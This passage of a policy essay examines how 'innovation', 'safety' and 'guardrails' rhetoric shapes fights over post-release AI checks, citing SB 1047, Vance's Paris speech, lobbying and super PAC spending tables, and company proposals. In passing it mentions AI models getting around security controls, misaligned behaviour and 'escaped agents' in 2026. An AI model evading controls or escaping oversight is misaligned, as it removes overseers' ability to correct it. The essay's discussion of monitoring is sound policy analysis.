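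An incident report is a kind of disclosure, so Thierer's argument allows for some checks after release. A duty to monitor fits his argument less well because, although it begins after release, it applies even to companies that have harmed nobody, unlike a lawsuit. Thierer would probably ask supporters of such a duty to prove that it was worth the cost.

Even people sympathetic to the slogan have found it vague. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) concedes that neither side has a precise definition of its principle or an agreed idea of what counts as technological harm. Critics suspect a political purpose, and Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarises a 2021 white paper by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who argue that some American and British policymakers have used such language to make precaution look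 like Luddite hostility to machines.

Opponents of California's SB 1047, a bill with duties both before and after release, used similar language. On 21 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation". A day later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements "premature" and warned that they would "stifle" American advances.

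OpenAI's letter mentions neither the bill's yearly audits nor its incident reports. The company mainly objects that a state, rather than the federal government, would be regulating matters of national security. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI does mention the bill's safety protocols and its new state board, but only to argue that the federal government should handle them.

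News coverage could also be incomplete. The Hill reported that the bill would have required safety testing before release, while AGORA's database entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* highlights the audits and incident reports. Someone who knew only about the tests might reasonably have expected delays.

When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, he warned of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". He also objected that it ignored smaller models, and said that California needed "proactive guardrails". The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doubts Newsom's explanation, because Newsom had earlier worried about a chilling effect on small developers and then faulted the bill for exempting them. The bill's supporters had also used the word "innovation". Its full title, in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), begins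 "Safe and Secure Innovation".

In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised a plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a case for permissionless innovation.

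But Vance's main examples were laws that generally do not make a company seek approval before launching a service. He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for its rules on removing content, and the GDPR for the "endless legal compliance costs" it imposes on smaller companies. His complaint about the GDPR is a real argument about the cost of continuing duties, and the study of apps that disappeared from Google's store gives it some support. But the complaint does not show that those duties are precautionary in Thierer's sense.

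The titles of American presidential orders changed as well. The title of Biden's 2023 order included the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Three days after revoking it, Trump signed one called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and the title of his June 2026 order included "innovation and security". Such titles don't reliably show how a document treats AI after release. Biden's order barely dealt with released AI, while the 2025 memorandum with "accelerating" in its title requires federal agencies to monitor their AI.

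In the EU, the favoured word is "simplification", which the European Commission put in the full title of its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act. The word fits the planned single portal for cybersecurity incidents better than it fits the 16-month delay to the rules for recruitment software, because delaying rules doesn't simplify them.

### Unseen benefits and unseen harms

Some people who call these checks anti-innovation sincerely believe that rules prevent benefits nobody sees. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, journalists can interview the victims, but if it delays a good one for two years, patients may die without knowing that a treatment existed. Regulators therefore have a reason to be too cautious, and voters have little reason to object.

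In his 1973 study, Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss by comparing the number of new American drugs before and after a 1962 law required proof that they worked. The number fell by more than half. *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a similar argument about dying cancer patients who have to wait for the FDA's permission. Thierer cites the 19th-century French economist Frédéric Bastiat, who warned against judging a policy only by its visible effects.

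This belief explains well why people oppose approval before sale. It explains opposition to incident reports only if the cost of reporting makes companies abandon useful products, which is possible for small companies but unlikely for OpenAI. The US Chamber of Commerce also treated the two requirements differently in its New York testimony.

Harms can also go unseen, such as those to misinformed voters and rejected job applicants. Anyone who takes Bastiat's warning about unseen effects seriously should therefore want some way to count these harms. Post-deployment testing is one of the few ways, so his warning partly supports the checks that people who cite it often oppose.

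### Who has a reason to organise

The economist Mancur Olson offered another explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a monitoring law would cost five AI developers $10 million a year each and save 100 million users $2 a year each. The users' total gain of $200 million a year would be four times the developers' total loss. But each developer would have good reason to hire lobbyists to fight the law, while few users would spend an afternoon defending it to save $2.

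A company that lobbies against these checks to save $10 million is unlikely to say so. It will persuade more people by citing a benefit that everyone shares, such as faster medical research or American leadership. An opponent who cites innovation may therefore be sincere or may just find the argument convenient, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone.

Political spending is easier to observe. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) covers lobbying by 11 companies and their trade associations. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (Digi.no), a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives figures for four companies, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives one for Meta.

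Much more money has gone into elections, often through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The totals come from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which retells an analysis by The Intercept.

| Type of spending | Period | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations | January to March 2026 | $20 million | Issue One |
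| Federal lobbying by Google | January to June 2026 | About $6.5 million | Digi.no |
| Federal lobbying by Microsoft | January to June 2026 | About $5 million | Digi.no |
| Federal lobbying by Anthropic | January to June 2026 | $3.53 million | Digi.no |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI | January to June 2026 | $2.22 million | Digi.no |
| Federal lobbying by Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | Gold |
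| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups | Before the 2026 midterms | Over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| Spending by the two largest AI super PAC networks | 2026 primaries | $50.7 million | Bot Mutiny |
| Spending by Leading the Future, one of the two networks | General election, to 26 October | $7.4 million | Bot Mutiny |

OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, from an implied total of roughly $1.2 million each in the first half of 2025. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that they spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, a record. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a further jump in the third quarter, as the industry faced bipartisan criticism and the prospect of more regulation. That timing fits Olson's theory.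 But the companies also lobby about other matters, such as data centres, so the totals don't show how much they spent opposing post-release checks.

The campaign money fits his theory less well, because AI companies and their backers fund opposing sides. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and its main donors include an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them. The other network, Public First, backs candidates who want stronger safeguards, and its political arm received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. The Campaign Legal Center's total of $180 million therefore doesn't measure the industry's spending against regulation.

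The two networks spent $21.3 million, or 42% of their primary spending, on one race. Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress that June. His defeat could make other politicians wary of sponsoring such bills, though nobody can tell how many votes the money changed. Bores said it "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

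These groups may not have said much to voters about innovation. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". If those examples are typical, the groups were spending to win allies in Congress rather than to persuade the public that monitoring is harmful.

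It also had limited success in November. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an interest in saying so, having spent millions on the other side.

### Faults a company would rather not find

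Legal risk can also make a company wary of monitoring. Suppose the hospital chatbot's developer runs a monthly test and finds that 3% of answers about kidney patients contain a wrong dose. If a patient takes one of those doses before the developer fixes the fault, the patient's lawyers can demand the test results and argue that the company knew about it. A competitor that never ran the test could say it didn't know its chatbot had such a fault.

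A company can be held liable for a risk it didn't know about, since courts can ask what a careful company would have known. But proof that its managers ignored a warning can make the case against it much stronger, as the allegation about Adam Raine's 377 flagged messages shows.

A company is unlikely to tell lawmakers that it opposes monitoring because of what the monitoring might reveal, so public statements are poor evidence for or against this explanation. Issue One discusses the industry's lobbying alongside its recent losses in court, but companies had other reasons to lobby that spring. Two months after the Raine family sued it, OpenAI published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, which suggests that legal risk is not always decisive.

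### Races between companies and countries

In September 2026, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for AI legislation, said that Congress should not "handcuff our country". He called it "extremely naive" to expect China to copy American limits, according to White, in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. Greg Casar, a House Democrat, answered this sort of argument by saying that AI is "not an arms race that you win".

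Guthrie's argument has some merit as an objection to a pause, since a country that stopped training models for a year could fall behind one that didn't, but much less as an objection to incident reports. The European Commission estimates that each report takes 12 hours, so even a hundred a year would take less than one full-time employee's working year at a company with thousands of employees.

Competition between companies can even be a reason for a common rule, because careful developers lose less by reporting their faults when their competitors must report theirs too. But it is harder for a state or country to impose such a rule when companies can move, or threaten to. OpenAI's letter on SB 1047 quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might "simply not release models in California".

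### One word for a licence and an incident report

People use "regulation" to mean bans, licences, tests, audits and forms. White reports that in the same week of September 2026, Casar wanted to pause the most advanced development, two senators were drafting a bill that could require government approval before some models launch, and Guthrie's committee was studying the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and incident reports. Someone who says regulation slows innovation could be right about the pause and wrong about the incident reports.

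This explanation has the most direct evidence, because the confusion appears in the documents. OpenAI objected to SB 1047 as a whole without discussing its incident reports, and Vance used the language of precaution for laws that apply while a service is running. But confusion alone doesn't explain why people keep repeating a broad claim after others have pointed out the difference. Opponents gain from leaving the term vague, since they can then cite the cost of a licence against a cheap reporting duty. Supporters sometimes help them by putting licences and reporting duties in the same bill.

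### Companies that ask for rules

By September 2026, some of the largest developers were asking for checks that their own industry had resisted. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI asked for independent assessments and alignment tests before release. It also asked for incident reports, compulsory monitoring for misaligned behaviour and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Stanciuc notes that these requests were close to what Brussels had "just agreed to thin out".

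Days later, OpenAI endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. It was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessments, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had already favoured federal rules in its 2024 letter, so the bigger change was in its attitude to state laws. In 2024 it warned of a "patchwork of state laws", but in 2026 it backed four California bills and hoped Congress would later turn state rules into a national standard.

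Other leaders focused on testing before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees. Elon Musk wanted rival companies to test one another's models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", which could also help them check promises about released models.

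That September, David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, dismissed the alarm behind many of these proposals. He called the claim that AI will make humanity extinct a "hoax" and said that existing rules already hold companies responsible for harmful tools. Even if he is right about extinction, that doesn't address wrong doses, sexualised images or outdated voting information. Existing law covers some of those harms, but victims often lack the evidence to use it. His view matters because the White House task force has asked his council for a report on AI risks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

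Sacks has also questioned the companies' motives. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to suit itself, for instance by making them too expensive for new competitors to follow. Vance made a similar point in Paris, saying that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Stanciuc similarly writes that a company that asks for regulation "is usually asking to be regulated in a particular way".

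Fixed compliance costs burden new rivals more than large developers, so the charge is plausible. But California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put their heavier duties on larger developers, which protects most start-ups. At least one item on OpenAI's list would also have been inconvenient for OpenAI. The company failed to send the EU a report it owed on the RubyGems incident, and a strict American duty to give notice could have caught the same kind of omission.

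OpenAI could sincerely want such rules and also expect them to burden its rivals more. Lawmakers can assess a rule without deciding which motive is stronger. They can ask whether the required tests would find faults, whether small companies could afford to comply, and whether the people judging the results depend on the tested companies for money. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside tests could become "a checkbox exercise" unless companies have to correct what the testers find.

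### "Safety" and "guardrails" are persuasive too

Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development in exchange for rules. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center survey published that April, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried that it would go too far.

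Both surveys were done before the escaped agents and public alarm of 2026. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes a "bipartisan backlash" since then that made AI super PACs change their tactics, so support for rules may have grown. But neither survey question separated approval before release from checks afterwards. Gallup also told people that the rules were for safety and that they might slow AI down, so its question included each side's favourite argument.

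Calling a rule a "safety" measure is persuasive because it implies that the rule works. But New York City barely enforced its hiring audits, and China's safety assessments partly measure censorship, so neither rule necessarily makes anyone safer. Similarly, a reporting duty can be called anti-innovation without stopping anyone from inventing anything.

"Guardrails" sounds even harder to oppose, since a roadside barrier doesn't slow careful drivers. Newsom called for guardrails in his message vetoing SB 1047, and Guthrie said Congress must work out the "proper guardrails" while warning against limits on American companies. A pollster could avoid all these words by asking whether a company should have to tell a regulator within 15 days that its chatbot may have contributed to someone's death.
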